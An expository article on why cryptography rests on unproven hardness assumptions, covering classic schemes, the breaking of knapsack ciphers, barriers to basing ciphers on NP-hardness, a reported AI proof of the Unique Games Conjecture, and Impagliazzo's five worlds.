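# Unproven Hardness Assumptions in Cryptography and Whether a Superhuman Mathematician Could Refute Them

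## Why cryptography rests on unproven assumptions

Cryptography is the study of how to keep messages private and prove who sent them when an adversary can listen in on the channel. It protects web browsing, messaging, payments and software updates. Nearly all of it is secure only if certain computational problems are hard, meaning they would take an unreasonable number of steps to solve. As MIT Technology Review's *Inside the quest for unbreakable encryption* (2023) explained, no one has yet found a suitable problem that is provably hard. Cryptographers rely instead on hardness assumptions, which are unproven claims that no efficient algorithm solves a given problem on the instances a cryptosystem uses.

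Factoring is the usual example. A laptop can multiply two 300-digit primes instantly, but nobody has published a practical way to recover them from the product on an ordinary computer. However, no theorem rules out such a method. benwr (2026) points out in *Some background on the possibility of an impending cryptographic disaster* that someone could in principle find one tomorrow. *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (AI Frontiers, 2026) takes the possibility seriously because AI systems have begun to settle old problems in mathematics.

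### The one-time pad and its price

The one-time pad is a cipher that needs no unproven assumption. Its key is a random string of bits, exactly as long as the message, and the sender adds the two bit by bit with the rule that 1 + 1 = 0. The message 0110 with the key 1011 becomes 1101. For an eavesdropper who intercepts 1101, each four-bit message is possible under exactly one key, such as 0000 with the key 1101 or 1111 with the key 0010. Since all the keys were equally likely, she learns nothing from the interception except the message's length. Claude Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), named this property perfect secrecy, meaning that the interception does not change the probability of any possible message. Unlimited computing power does not help the eavesdropper, so the security is unconditional.

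Shannon proved that perfect secrecy requires at least as many possible keys as possible messages. An eavesdropper with unlimited time can decrypt the intercepted text under every key, and if there are fewer keys than messages, at least one possible message never appears, so she can rule it out. Users can't reuse a key either, because adding the two ciphertexts cancels the key and leaves the sum of the two messages. Anyone who wants to send a gigabyte must therefore first deliver a gigabyte of key securely. Each pair of users also needs its own key. Diffie and Hellman (1976), in *New Directions in Cryptography*, counted (n² − n)/2 pairs among n users, or about 500 billion for a million users.

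Practical ciphers use short keys, so they lose perfect secrecy after very little text. Shannon estimated the amount of ciphertext needed to determine the key as the size of the key divided by the redundancy of the language per letter, which is about 55 letters for a 128-bit key and English text. Beyond that point, only one key is likely to turn the ciphertext into sensible English, and the message is protected only by the work of finding that key. Public-key systems, in which each user publishes one key and keeps another secret, have only this protection from the start. As Diffie and Hellman noted, the public key determines the secret one, so a long enough search always finds it.

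This weaker kind of security is called computational security. Stinson (1995), in *Cryptography*, suggests calling a system computationally secure if the best algorithm for breaking it needs at least N operations, for some very large N, but concedes that nobody can prove this of any practical system. The difficulty is that the best algorithm may be one that no one has thought of yet.

### What "hard" means

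An algorithm is efficient if its running time is at most some fixed power of the length of its input. The school method of multiplying two n-digit numbers is efficient because it takes about n² small steps. Trying every n-bit key takes 2ⁿ steps, which is inefficient. Length here means the number of digits, so dividing N by every number up to √N is also inefficient. If N has n bits, this takes about 2^(n/2) divisions.

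An attacker can always guess, so a definition of security must allow attacks some chance of success. It requires that this chance be negligible, meaning that it eventually falls below 1/n^c for every constant c as n grows. For example, the chance of guessing an n-bit key in one try is 1/2ⁿ, which is negligible.

The complexity class P contains the problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time, such as multiplication. NP contains the problems whose solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time. For example, finding the factors of a 600-digit number may be infeasible, but checking a proposed pair takes one multiplication. Diffie and Hellman observed that breaking a fast cipher is never harder than solving a problem in NP, because an attacker who guesses the right key can confirm it by running the cipher. This kind of computational security would therefore fail if P equaled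 NP, and nobody has proved that the two differ. Mathematicians have proved that some problems lie outside P, but nobody has shown that any of them are in NP, where a code-breaker's problems are.

A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to invert on random inputs. Diffie and Hellman's example is a login system that stores f(password) instead of the password. The computer checks a login by computing f again, while a thief who copies the file has to invert f. Hardness depends on how the inputs are chosen. Half of all whole numbers are even, which makes one factor obvious, so the claim that factoring is hard has to be about numbers chosen in a particular way, normally as products of two large random primes.

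A reduction is a procedure that turns any solver for one problem into a solver for another. For example, someone with a machine that can only square numbers can use it to multiply, since xy = ((x + y)² − x² − y²)/2. This reduces multiplication to squaring, so squaring cannot be much easier than multiplication.

Cryptographers state the strength of a system in bits of security, the base-2 logarithm of the number of operations the best known attack needs. A cipher with a 128-bit key and no known attack better than trying every key has about 128 bits of security. The figure is based only on attacks found so far, so it can drop suddenly if someone finds a better one.

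### Diffie–Hellman and RSA

Diffie and Hellman's key exchange lets two strangers agree on a secret over a line that anyone can tap. They publicly fix a prime and a base, say 23 and 5. Alice picks a secret exponent, 3, and sends 5³ mod 23 = 10, the remainder when 125 is divided by 23. Bob picks 9 and sends 5⁹ mod 23 = 11. Alice raises Bob's number to her own exponent, 11³ mod 23 = 20, and Bob does the same with hers, 10⁹ mod 23 = 20. Both now hold 5²⁷ mod 23, which never crossed the line. An eavesdropper who saw 23, 5, 10 and 11 could recover Alice's exponent by finding which power of 5 gives 10 mod 23. This is an example of the discrete logarithm problem, which is to find x given g and g^x in a group. With a prime as small as 23, it takes a minute on paper. For a 200-bit prime, Diffie and Hellman estimated that an honest user would need at most 400 multiplications for each calculation, while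 the eavesdropper would need about 2¹⁰⁰ operations, or 100 bits of security. Such a prime offers far less security today because people have found better algorithms.

The exchange assumes something stronger than the hardness of discrete logarithms. It assumes that an eavesdropper who knows g^a and g^b cannot feasibly compute g^(ab), which is now called the computational Diffie–Hellman problem. Anyone who can take discrete logarithms can solve this problem. Diffie and Hellman admitted that they had no proof of the converse, though they could see no way to get the key without first finding one of the exponents.

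*A Method for Obtaining Digital Signatures and Public-Key Cryptosystems* (Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1978) gave the first full public-key encryption scheme, RSA. The receiver chooses two secret primes p and q and publishes their product n together with an exponent e. She keeps secret a second exponent d, chosen so that ed leaves remainder 1 when divided by (p − 1)(q − 1). The sender encrypts a number M by computing C = M^e mod n, and the receiver decrypts C by computing C^d mod n, which equals M by a theorem of Euler and Fermat. In the paper's example, p = 47, q = 59, n = 2773, e = 17 and d = 157. The letters "IT" become 0920, since I is the ninth letter and T the twentieth. Encryption gives 920¹⁷ mod 2773 = 948, and decryption gives 948¹⁵⁷ mod 2773 = 920.

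RSA relies on the assumption that taking e-th roots modulo n is hard without knowing p and q. Factoring n is one way to do it, since the factors give (p − 1)(q − 1), which gives d. A partial converse also holds, because an attacker who learns (p − 1)(q − 1) can factor n. For example, if n = 2773 and (p − 1)(q − 1) = 2668, then p + q = 2773 − 2668 + 1 = 106 and (p − q)² = 106² − 4 × 2773 = 144, so p and q differ by 12 and must be 59 and 47. Knowing d is also enough to factor n, by a slightly longer method, so recovering the secret key is as hard as factoring.

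Reading an RSA message might be easier than factoring, because an attacker might be able to extract the root M without finding d or the factors. Rivest and colleagues conjectured that any general method of breaking RSA would yield an efficient factoring algorithm, but said they could not prove it. The question is still open, and the partial results are mixed. Boneh and Venkatesan, in *Breaking RSA May Not Be Equivalent to Factoring* (1998), studied RSA with a small exponent such as e = 3. They considered possible proofs of equivalence that use only addition, subtraction and multiplication and call on the RSA-breaker a limited number of times. They showed that any such proof could be converted into a factoring algorithm that needs no RSA-breaker, so no proof of this type exists unless factoring is easy. Aggarwal and Maurer, in *Breaking RSA Generically is Equivalent to Factoring* (2009), showed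 that any RSA-breaker that uses only the ring operations, and not the numbers' representation in bits, can be converted into a factoring algorithm.

The two results are compatible. The first rules out one way to prove that breaking RSA is equivalent to factoring, and the second rules out one kind of attack that bypasses factoring. Both leave open an attack that exploits the bits of the numbers. Neither paper shows a weakness in RSA, and cryptographers seem to worry less about the gap between RSA and factoring than about whether factoring itself is hard.

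### What a security proof proves

Cryptographers publish many proofs of security. These proofs are reductions, which show that anyone who can break the scheme can also solve some problem X. Michael Rabin's 1979 variant of RSA has an unusually clean reduction. The scheme encrypts a message M by squaring it, C = M² mod n, so reading the message means finding a square root modulo n.

Anyone who can break Rabin's scheme by finding square roots modulo n can also factor n. Suppose a box finds these roots, and let n = 77. We pick a random number, say 10, and give the box 10² mod 77 = 23. The number 23 has four square roots modulo 77: 10, 32, 45 and 67. The box receives no information about which one we started with, so half the time it returns 32 or 45. If it returns 45, we subtract 10 to get 35, which shares the factor 7 with 77. If it returns 10 or 67, we try another random number. This takes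 two attempts on average, and the same procedure works for a 600-digit modulus.

This theorem, which has no known equivalent for RSA, implies that Rabin's scheme is secure if factoring is hard. The scheme's security therefore still depends on an unproven assumption about factoring. As evidence for that assumption, Rivest and colleagues could offer only that famous mathematicians, including Fermat and Legendre, had worked on factoring for three hundred years without finding a fast method. They also wrote that "no techniques exist to prove that an encryption scheme is secure".

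A reduction is still useful because it ties the security of a new scheme, which few people have tried to break, to a problem that many people have attacked for a long time. The drawback is that many schemes end up depending on the same problem. If a thousand protocols rely on the hardness of factoring, one good factoring algorithm would void the security guarantees of them all.

A proof also covers only the kind of attack it describes. Rabin's proof concerns an eavesdropper who sees the public key and a ciphertext. If an attacker can trick the receiver into decrypting numbers he chooses and returning the results, he can use the algebra from the proof to recover the secret factors of her public key.

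### Measuring attacks

The cost of the best attacks on factoring and discrete logarithms often falls between polynomial and exponential, and number theorists have a notation for the range. For a number N,

L[a, c] = exp((c + o(1)) (ln N)^a (ln ln N)^(1−a)),

where o(1) stands for a quantity that shrinks to zero as N grows. The parameter a does most of the work. At a = 0 the formula reduces to (ln N)^c, a power of the number of digits, which is polynomial time. At a = 1 it is N^c, which is exponential in the number of digits. Anything strictly in between is subexponential: slower to grow than every true exponential, faster than every polynomial.

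The fastest factoring method that Rivest and colleagues knew of was an unpublished one by Richard Schroeppel, which took about exp(√(ln n · ln ln n)) steps, or L[1/2, 1]. The table compares their figures for it with figures for an older method by John Pollard, which takes about n^(1/4) steps, and for a hypothetical polynomial algorithm with a = 0 and c = 3. It treats the o(1) term as zero and ignores constant factors.

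| Digits in n | Imaginary polynomial method, L[0, 3] | Schroeppel, L[1/2, 1] | Pollard, L[1, 1/4] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.5 × 10⁶ | 1.4 × 10¹⁰ | 3 × 10¹² |
| 100 | 1.2 × 10⁷ | 2.3 × 10¹⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 200 | 9.8 × 10⁷ | 1.2 × 10²³ | 10⁵⁰ |

At the million steps per second that Rivest and colleagues assumed, Schroeppel's method needs about four hours to factor a 50-digit number and 3.8 billion years to factor a 200-digit one, the length they recommended. In modern terms, a 200-digit key had about 77 bits of security, compared with 166 if Pollard's method had been the best attack. If anyone found an algorithm like the one in the first column, they could factor a 200-digit number in under two minutes. Longer keys would not solve the problem, because doubling the number of digits would make the attacker's work only eight times greater.

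Shor, in *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Prime Factorization and Discrete Logarithms on a Quantum Computer*, first presented in 1994, showed that a quantum computer could factor integers and find discrete logarithms in a number of steps polynomial in the number of digits. Rabin's theorem still holds, but it no longer guarantees security against an attacker with a large quantum computer, because its premise that factoring is hard is false for that attacker. No one has yet built a large enough machine. Broughton, Bergamaschi and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, estimate that solving the 256-bit discrete logarithms protecting most blockchains would take fewer than 1,200 logical (error-corrected) qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, a basic three-qubit operation. The systems now replacing RSA and Diffie–Hellman rest mostly on problems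 about lattices and error-correcting codes, which nobody has proved hard either.

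## Why NP-hard problems do not give secure ciphers

A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it also lies in NP. NP-complete problems are therefore the hardest problems in NP. Nobody has shown that factoring is one of them, and most complexity theorists doubt that it is. NP-complete problems are appealing as a basis for ciphers because, if breaking a cipher always meant solving one, its security would seem to follow from P ≠ NP alone, which is a much safer assumption than the hardness of factoring.

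One flaw in this argument is that NP-completeness concerns the worst case. It implies that every efficient algorithm fails on some instances (unless P = NP), but a cipher needs nearly all of its keys to be hard to break. Many NP-complete problems are easy on average, as Odlyzko points out in *The Rise and Fall of Knapsack Cryptosystems*. For example, it is NP-complete to decide whether the vertices of a graph can be coloured with three colours so that no edge joins two of the same colour. Herbert Wilf showed in 1984 that simple trial and error settles this for a random graph in about 200 steps on average, however large the graph, because nearly every random graph contains a small cluster that needs a fourth colour.

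A cipher also can't use just any hard instance of an NP-hard problem. The receiver has to be able to read the message, so the designer starts from an instance with a known solution or a hidden shortcut and disguises it. The disguised instances may all share a weakness that general ones lack. An attacker also sometimes needs only a nearly best solution, which can be easy to find even when finding the best one is NP-hard.

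### The Merkle–Hellman knapsack

Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman made the most famous attempt to base a cipher on an NP-hard problem in 1978. They used the knapsack problem, or subset sum, in which the task is to find numbers in a list (the weights) that add up to a given total. The general problem is NP-complete, but it is easy if the list is superincreasing, meaning that each weight is larger than the sum of all the earlier ones. Merkle and Hellman tried to disguise a superincreasing list as an ordinary one.

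Suppose the receiver starts with the secret weights 2, 3, 7, 13 and 27, which sum to 52. She picks a modulus larger than the sum, say 61, and a multiplier that shares no factor with it, say 56. She multiplies each secret weight by 56, takes the remainder modulo 61, and publishes the results: 51, 46, 26, 57 and 48. In a real key she would also shuffle them.

To send the bits 01101, the sender adds the second, third and fifth public weights and transmits 46 + 26 + 48 = 120. The receiver reverses the multiplication by 56 by multiplying by 12, since 56 × 12 leaves remainder 1 modulo 61. The result, 12 × 120 mod 61 = 37, is the sum of the corresponding secret weights. The first four secret weights sum to only 25, so the total must include 27, and the fifth bit is 1. That leaves 10, which is less than 13, so the fourth bit is 0. Since 10 = 7 + 3, the third and second bits are 1 and the first is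 0. The message is 01101.

The scheme was attractive because it was fast. Odlyzko estimates that, with 100 weights of about 200 bits each, it could run more than 100 times faster than RSA with a 500-bit modulus. An eavesdropper who treated the public weights as an ordinary knapsack would have needed on the order of 2⁵⁰ operations with the best general algorithm then known.

### How the disguise leaked

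Adi Shamir, one of the inventors of RSA, first argued in *The Cryptographic Security of Compact Knapsacks* that, under certain assumptions, finding the scheme's hidden trapdoor is as hard as solving general knapsacks. In spring 1982 he announced a polynomial-time attack, which he published as *A Polynomial Time Algorithm for Breaking the Basic Merkle-Hellman Cryptosystem* (1983).

The attack exploits the fact that one secret multiplication links every public weight to its secret weight. Take a public weight a and its secret weight b. Since 12a leaves remainder b modulo 61, there is a whole number k with 12a = 61k + b. Dividing by 61a gives

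12/61 − k/a = b/(61a).

When b is small, the right-hand side is tiny, so k/a lies just below 12/61 ≈ 0.1967. The same is true for every small secret weight.

| Secret weight b | Public weight a | k | k/a | 11a mod 56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51 | 10 | 0.1961 | 1 |
| 3 | 46 | 9 | 0.1957 | 2 |
| 7 | 26 | 5 | 0.1923 | 6 |
| 13 | 57 | 11 | 0.1930 | 11 |
| 27 | 48 | 9 | 0.1875 | 24 |

An eavesdropper knows only the public weights, so she looks for fractions with those weights as denominators that lie close together. She finds a cluster that includes 10/51, tries fractions slightly above 10/51, and soon reaches 11/56. Multiplying the public weights by 11 modulo 56 gives 1, 2, 6, 11 and 24, another superincreasing list with a sum less than 56. She then computes 11 × 120 mod 56 = 32 = 24 + 6 + 2 and reads the message 01101. She can do this without recovering the receiver's 12 and 61 because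 any pair that produces a superincreasing list in this way works.

With five weights she could have tried all 32 messages. At full size, with 100 weights, the coincidence is much more striking. The public weights and the modulus have about 200 bits, but the smallest secret weights have only about 100. If k₁ and k₂ belong to two of the smallest secret weights, then k₂a₁ and k₁a₂ have about 400 bits and differ by only about 2¹⁰⁰, so they agree in roughly their first 300 bits. Shamir used five such weights, and in most cases only one set of k values fits them all. He found it with Hendrik Lenstra's algorithm for integer programming, the problem of finding whole numbers that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. The algorithm takes polynomial time if the number of unknowns is fixed. The eavesdropper doesn't know which public weights come from the five smallest secret ones, but she can try every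 choice, since there are only about n⁵ of them.

Lagarias, in *Knapsack Public Key Cryptosystems and Diophantine Approximation*, showed that the ratios of the public weights have "unusually good" approximations by fractions with a smaller common denominator. Only a vanishing share of random lists have approximations this good, so the disguised list does not look like a random one. Merkle and Hellman had proposed multiplying several times with different moduli, but Lagarias found that these approximations remain even then. Ernest Brickell broke the version with repeated multiplication in 1984.

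Shamir's attack works only on knapsacks with this hidden structure. Lenstra pointed this out in *Integer Programming and Cryptography* after *Scientific American* reported that Shamir had solved the knapsack problem itself. Even among the structured knapsacks, the attack does not always work. Lagarias proved that one variant breaks at least a fraction 1 − c/n of the keys, where c depends on how much longer the ciphertext is than the message. That is enough to defeat the cipher because, as Shamir put it, "a cryptosystem becomes useless when most of its keys can be efficiently cryptanalyzed".

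### Lattice reduction and low-density knapsacks

Another group of attacks uses lattices to solve the knapsack directly, without trying to undo the disguise. A lattice is the set of all whole-number combinations of some given vectors, which form its basis. The same lattice has many bases, and its short vectors can be hard to find from a basis of long, nearly parallel vectors. For example, take the basis (5, 2) and (13, 6). Subtracting three times the first vector from the second gives (−2, 0), and adding twice that to (5, 2) gives (1, 2). These two new vectors generate the same lattice and are much shorter.

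The LLL algorithm, which Arjen Lenstra, Hendrik Lenstra and László Lovász published in 1982, does this in any number of dimensions. It repeatedly subtracts multiples of earlier basis vectors from later ones and swaps two neighbouring vectors only when the swap makes progress by a fixed proportion, which keeps the number of swaps polynomial. In n dimensions, the first vector it returns is at most 2^((n−1)/2) times as long as the shortest nonzero vector in the lattice. This guarantee is weak for large n, but LLL usually does much better in practice.

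Lagarias and Odlyzko, in *Solving Low-Density Subset Sum Problems*, turned a knapsack into a lattice. For the example above, they would use the six vectors

(1, 0, 0, 0, 0, −51), (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, −46), (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, −26), (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, −57), (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, −48), (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 120).

Adding the second, third, fifth and sixth vectors gives (0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0). The last coordinate is 0 because 46 + 26 + 48 = 120, and the first five are the message. This vector is very short because its entries are all 0 or 1, so an attacker can run LLL and check whether it appears in the output.

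The attack works best when the weights are large, because the other vectors in the lattice then tend to be long. Lagarias and Odlyzko measured the size of the weights by the density, which is n divided by the number of bits in the largest weight. They proved that for almost all knapsacks with density below 0.645, the message is the shortest nonzero vector in the lattice. Later modifications raised the limit to about 0.94. The standard Merkle–Hellman parameters have a density of about 0.5.

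Finding the shortest vector is hard in general, and Lagarias and Odlyzko could only prove that LLL succeeds at much lower densities, around 1/n. At those densities, the vector encoding the message is so much shorter than the other candidate vectors that even a crude approximation algorithm finds it exactly. Their experiments suggested that LLL also works well above this range. *Improving Lagarias-Odlyzko Algorithm For Average-Case Subset Sum* (2024), which could be seen as a refinement of the same approach, still describes the original as the only known method for low-density instances.

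These attacks left designers few usable densities. A cipher's density can't go much above 1, because different messages would then have the same sum and the receiver couldn't tell them apart. Low-density ciphers are vulnerable to lattice reduction, while at high densities, as Lagarias and Odlyzko noted, the trapdoor is harder to conceal. A few schemes survived the first attacks. Odlyzko singled out one by Benny Chor and Ronald Rivest as unbroken, but Serge Vaudenay broke it at its proposed parameters in 1998.

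### Obstacles to a better proof

Merkle and Hellman had no proof that breaking their cipher was as hard as the general knapsack problem. Several theorems suggest that even a better-designed cipher is unlikely to have such a proof, or at least that the proof could not take the usual form.

Gilles Brassard found the first obstacle in 1979. Suppose every ciphertext decrypts to exactly one message, and consider whether the third bit of that message is 1. The message is a short proof of the answer, whether it is yes or no, because anyone can encrypt the message and compare the result with the ciphertext. The question is therefore in both NP and co-NP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short, checkable proofs. If it were also NP-hard, NP would equal co-NP. Every knapsack problem with no solution would then have a short proof that it has none, which most complexity theorists doubt.

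Brassard's argument assumes that decryption is unique and that anyone can recognise a valid public key, but some systems do not meet these conditions. Around 1980, Abraham Lempel, Shimon Even and Yacov Yacobi described a public-key system in which an efficient way to find the secret key for every public key would imply P = NP. The system is still useless, because an efficient algorithm finds the secret key for almost all public keys.

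A cipher designer therefore needs a reduction from the worst case to the average case, which would turn any algorithm that breaks most random keys into one that solves every instance of an NP-complete problem. Joan Feigenbaum and Lance Fortnow (1993) studied non-adaptive reductions, which fix all their queries to the solver before receiving any answers. In the reductions they considered, each query, taken alone, is a random instance from a distribution that depends only on the input's length. They showed that no NP-complete problem has such a reduction to itself unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its third level. The hierarchy is a sequence of complexity classes that starts with P and NP and continues with classes defined by more alternations of "there exists" and "for all". Most theorists expect every level to be larger than the one below.

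Their proof shows how such a reduction would let an untrusted prover convince a sceptic that a knapsack has no solution. The sceptic runs the reduction many times and sends all the queries it generates to the prover, who must back up each "yes" with a solution. The prover can therefore lie only by answering "no" when the truth is "yes". But the distribution of the queries does not depend on the knapsack, so with a short piece of advice for each input length, the sceptic knows roughly how many answers should be "yes". If the prover lies too often, the sceptic will see too few.

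Andrej Bogdanov and Luca Trevisan (2006) allowed the questions to depend on the input and extended the result to non-adaptive reductions from an NP-complete problem to any NP problem on random instances that an efficient algorithm can generate. Adi Akavia, Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Dana Moshkovitz (2006) showed that a non-adaptive reduction to inverting a one-way function would have an even stronger consequence, a collapse to the second level. They also claimed a result for adaptive reductions, which choose later questions based on earlier answers, but only for functions for which one can verify how many inputs give a particular output. They withdrew that claim in 2010 because of an error in the proof, and Bogdanov and Christina Brzuska proved it in 2015.

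These theorems do not rule out a proof that P ≠ NP implies the existence of one-way functions. Such a proof could use an adaptive reduction to general one-way functions, or it could examine the attacker's code instead of using only its answers to queries. The theorems also do not apply to reductions from problems that are not NP-hard, so some lattice problems can have worst-case guarantees.

### The Unique Games proof

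In October 2026 an AI system proved the Unique Games Conjecture, one of the best-known conjectures about NP-hardness, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The result helps show how little such theorems offer a cipher designer. In *Hardness of Approximation*, an instance of the problem is a system of equations of the form xᵢ − xⱼ = c, modulo some number. If all the equations can hold together, a solution is easy to find, because guessing one unknown determines every unknown that shares an equation with it, then the unknowns that share equations with those, and so on. This method breaks down if even a few equations conflict with the rest. According to the conjecture, for any small ε and a large enough modulus, it is NP-hard to distinguish systems in which a fraction 1 − ε of the equations can hold together from systems in which at most a fraction ε can.

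OpenAI released the proof on 6 October along with hundreds of other results (Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, 2026). It came with a certificate in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Researchers had heard rumours weeks earlier, and Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists rushing to publish a milestone of their own. In January, Gasarch had expected a proof to take another 10 to 20 years (*AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, 2026). Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper nearly unreadable without AI help and reported that it "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test".

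The theorem closes much of the gap between exact and approximate solutions. One example is Max-Cut, the problem of splitting a graph's vertices into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. In the 1990s, Michel Goemans and David Williamson found an efficient algorithm that always gets at least 87.8% of the maximum. Guaranteeing 88% is now known to be NP-hard. Aaronson explains that for a whole range of problems, it is NP-hard to do even slightly better than a standard method called semidefinite programming.

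All of this hardness is still worst-case. The proof gives no way to generate instances that are hard on average, let alone ones with a secret solution that the receiver knows. The obvious way to generate them fails. *unique games a three act play* (2010) recounts a series of papers showing that Unique Games is easy on expander graphs, which have no bottlenecks between large groups of vertices. Random graphs are usually expanders, so a designer who chose secret values for the unknowns, wrote down equations between random pairs and corrupted a small fraction of them would almost always produce a system that the algorithms in those papers can handle.

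## Impagliazzo's five worlds

A cipher designer has to generate hard problems together with their solutions, and P ≠ NP may not guarantee that this is possible. Impagliazzo's *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (1995) describes five possible worlds that differ in how far anyone can do this. Researchers still use his names for these worlds and have not ruled out any of them.

Impagliazzo illustrates each world with a story. According to legend, the young Carl Friedrich Gauss embarrassed his teacher by summing the numbers from 1 to 100 in moments. Impagliazzo names the teacher Grouse and imagines him plotting revenge. Grouse wants to set a problem that Gauss can't solve, but he must be able to show the class the answer afterwards. Grouse corresponds to a cipher's user and Gauss to the attacker.

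The paper treats every polynomial-time algorithm as practical and assumes that people know every algorithm that exists. The second assumption matters for real cryptography. If P = NP but nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for NP-complete problems, our ciphers work only until somebody finds one.

### Algorithmica

In Algorithmica, P = NP, or at least a randomised algorithm solves every NP problem efficiently. Grouse can't stump Gauss, because the class must be able to check Grouse's answer, and Gauss can turn any method of checking answers into a method of finding them.

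The same reasoning shows that no one-way function exists if P = NP. For any function f that is easy to compute, the problem of deciding, given y and a string of bits p, whether some input x starts with p and satisfies f(x) = y is in NP, because anyone can check a proposed x by computing f. If P = NP, an efficient algorithm solves this problem, and an attacker can use it to find such an x one bit at a time.

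In the earlier Diffie–Hellman example, the attacker wants a five-bit x with 5ˣ mod 23 = 10. She asks whether some solution starts with 0, then 00, then 000, and each time the answer is yes. No solution starts with 0000, so the fourth bit must be 1. The string 00010 fails too, so x = 00011, or 3. A 128-bit key would take 128 questions. To attack a cipher, she lets f map the key to the encryption of a message she already knows. To attack a public-key system, she lets f map the key generator's random bits to the public key. *Impagliazzo's Five Worlds* (Kabanets and Andrews, 2011) concludes more generally that cryptography is dead in this world.

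The practical damage would depend on the algorithm's speed. One that took n¹⁰⁰ steps would need 10²⁰⁰ steps for a 100-bit input, too many to threaten anyone. If the algorithm were fast, only methods that don't rely on computational hardness, such as the one-time pad, would remain secure. Two people who already share a secret key could still authenticate a limited number of messages, and with a quantum channel they could use quantum key distribution to generate more key. People without a shared key would have to rely on physical security. The same fast algorithm would also let computers design optimal circuits and find a proof of any theorem in roughly the time needed to write the proof down.

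P versus NP was still open in late November 2026, according to Ya Libnan's *AI’s assault on the impossible* (2026), although OpenAI and Anthropic had just published competing proofs about a related problem.

### Heuristica

In Heuristica, some NP problems are hard in the worst case, but every NP problem is easy on average over any distribution of instances that an efficient algorithm can sample from. One exact definition of "easy on average" requires an algorithm that takes an instance of length n and a tolerance δ and runs in time polynomial in n/δ. The algorithm may give up on a fraction δ of the instances, but it must never give a wrong answer.

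Hard problems exist in Heuristica, but they are hard to find. Grouse might need a week to find a problem that takes Gauss a day, and a year to find one that takes him a month. Ciphers are no more secure than in Algorithmica, because a key generator is an efficient sampler and an attacker can break nearly all the keys it produces. Users could search for the rare strong keys, but Impagliazzo points out that attackers are usually willing to put in far more effort than legitimate users.

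For other purposes, Heuristica could be noticeably worse than Algorithmica. Suppose that solving a problem takes twice as long as thinking it up, and that each solution leads to the next problem. If the first problem takes time T to think up, it takes 2T to solve. The second problem then takes 3T to reach and 6T to solve. The time triples with every step and soon becomes unmanageable.

### Pessiland

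In Pessiland, some NP problems are hard on average, but one-way functions do not exist. Impagliazzo considers this the worst of the five worlds. Grouse can easily produce problems that Gauss can't solve, but Grouse can't solve them either.

Any method of generating solved problems would give the attacker a way to solve them. Suppose Grouse's program uses random bits r to produce a problem and its solution, and let f(r) be the problem alone. Without one-way functions, Gauss can invert f to find bits r′ that produce the same problem, then run the program on r′ to get a solution. A legitimate user has no advantage over an eavesdropper, so the defender is again left with unconditional methods like the one-time pad.

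Pessiland has some consolations. Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin showed that, without one-way functions, a computer could learn to imitate an unknown algorithm from its inputs and outputs. It could also compress data almost optimally if given the process that generated the data.

### Minicrypt

In Minicrypt, one-way functions exist, but two strangers cannot agree on a secret over a public channel. Grouse can finally beat Gauss with a problem whose answer he already knows. He picks x at random, announces f(x) for a one-way function f, and asks Gauss for an input that gives this output.

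One-way functions are enough to build pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from random bits. The construction is simplest if f is also a permutation, meaning that it shuffles the n-bit strings. The seed consists of two random strings, x and r, and the generator outputs f(x), r and one extra bit. The extra bit is the sum of the bits of x at the positions where r has a 1, using the same addition as the one-time pad. For x = 1011 and r = 0110, it is 0 + 1 = 1. Oded Goldreich and Levin proved that anyone who could predict this bit from f(x) and r noticeably better than by guessing could invert f. The output therefore looks random, and it is one bit longer than the seed. Repeating the process produces as many bits as needed. Johan Håstad, Impagliazzo, Levin and Michael Luby proved that a pseudorandom generator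 can be built from any one-way function, even if it is not a permutation.

A generator removes the main drawback of the one-time pad, which is that the key must be as long as the message. Two people who share a 128-bit key can stretch it into a gigabyte of pad and add that to their message. An eavesdropper who learned anything about the message could use the same method to distinguish the pad from random bits.

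One-way functions also give digital signatures. In Leslie Lamport's scheme, Alice picks two random strings x₀ and x₁ and publishes f(x₀) and f(x₁). She signs the bit 0 by revealing x₀ or the bit 1 by revealing x₁. To change the bit, a forger has to invert f. Each pair of strings can sign only one bit, but John Rompel showed in 1990 that any one-way function is enough to sign many long messages with one public key. Software updates could therefore remain safe in Minicrypt. An online shop and a new customer, however, would need to exchange a key by some secure route before they could communicate privately.

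### Cryptomania

In Cryptomania, two people can agree on a secret using only public messages. Grouse and his favourite pupil can talk in front of the whole class and settle on a problem that they can both solve but Gauss cannot, even though he hears every word. Secret agreement implies that one-way functions exist, so everything possible for the defender in Minicrypt is also possible here. Known protocols also use trapdoor functions, which are easy to invert with a secret key. Trapdoor functions make many other applications possible, including electronic voting and anonymous digital cash.

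Impagliazzo thought the real world looked most like Cryptomania, but he called public-key cryptography "fragile at best". He counted only variants of RSA, Rabin and Diffie–Hellman as secure candidates, so fast algorithms for factoring and discrete logarithms would have broken every system on his list. He omitted Robert McEliece's 1978 system based on error-correcting codes, and researchers have since added systems based on lattices, so this is less of a worry now.

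### Attempts to rule out Heuristica

Ruling out Heuristica requires proving that if NP is hard in the worst case, it is also hard on average. The theorems of Feigenbaum, Fortnow, Bogdanov and Trevisan are obstacles to the usual kind of reduction, which treats the average-case solver as a black box. In 2018 Shuichi Hirahara avoided these obstacles for a problem about time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity. For a string x, Kᵗ(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps. A string of a million zeros has a very short program, but most strings have no program much shorter than themselves.

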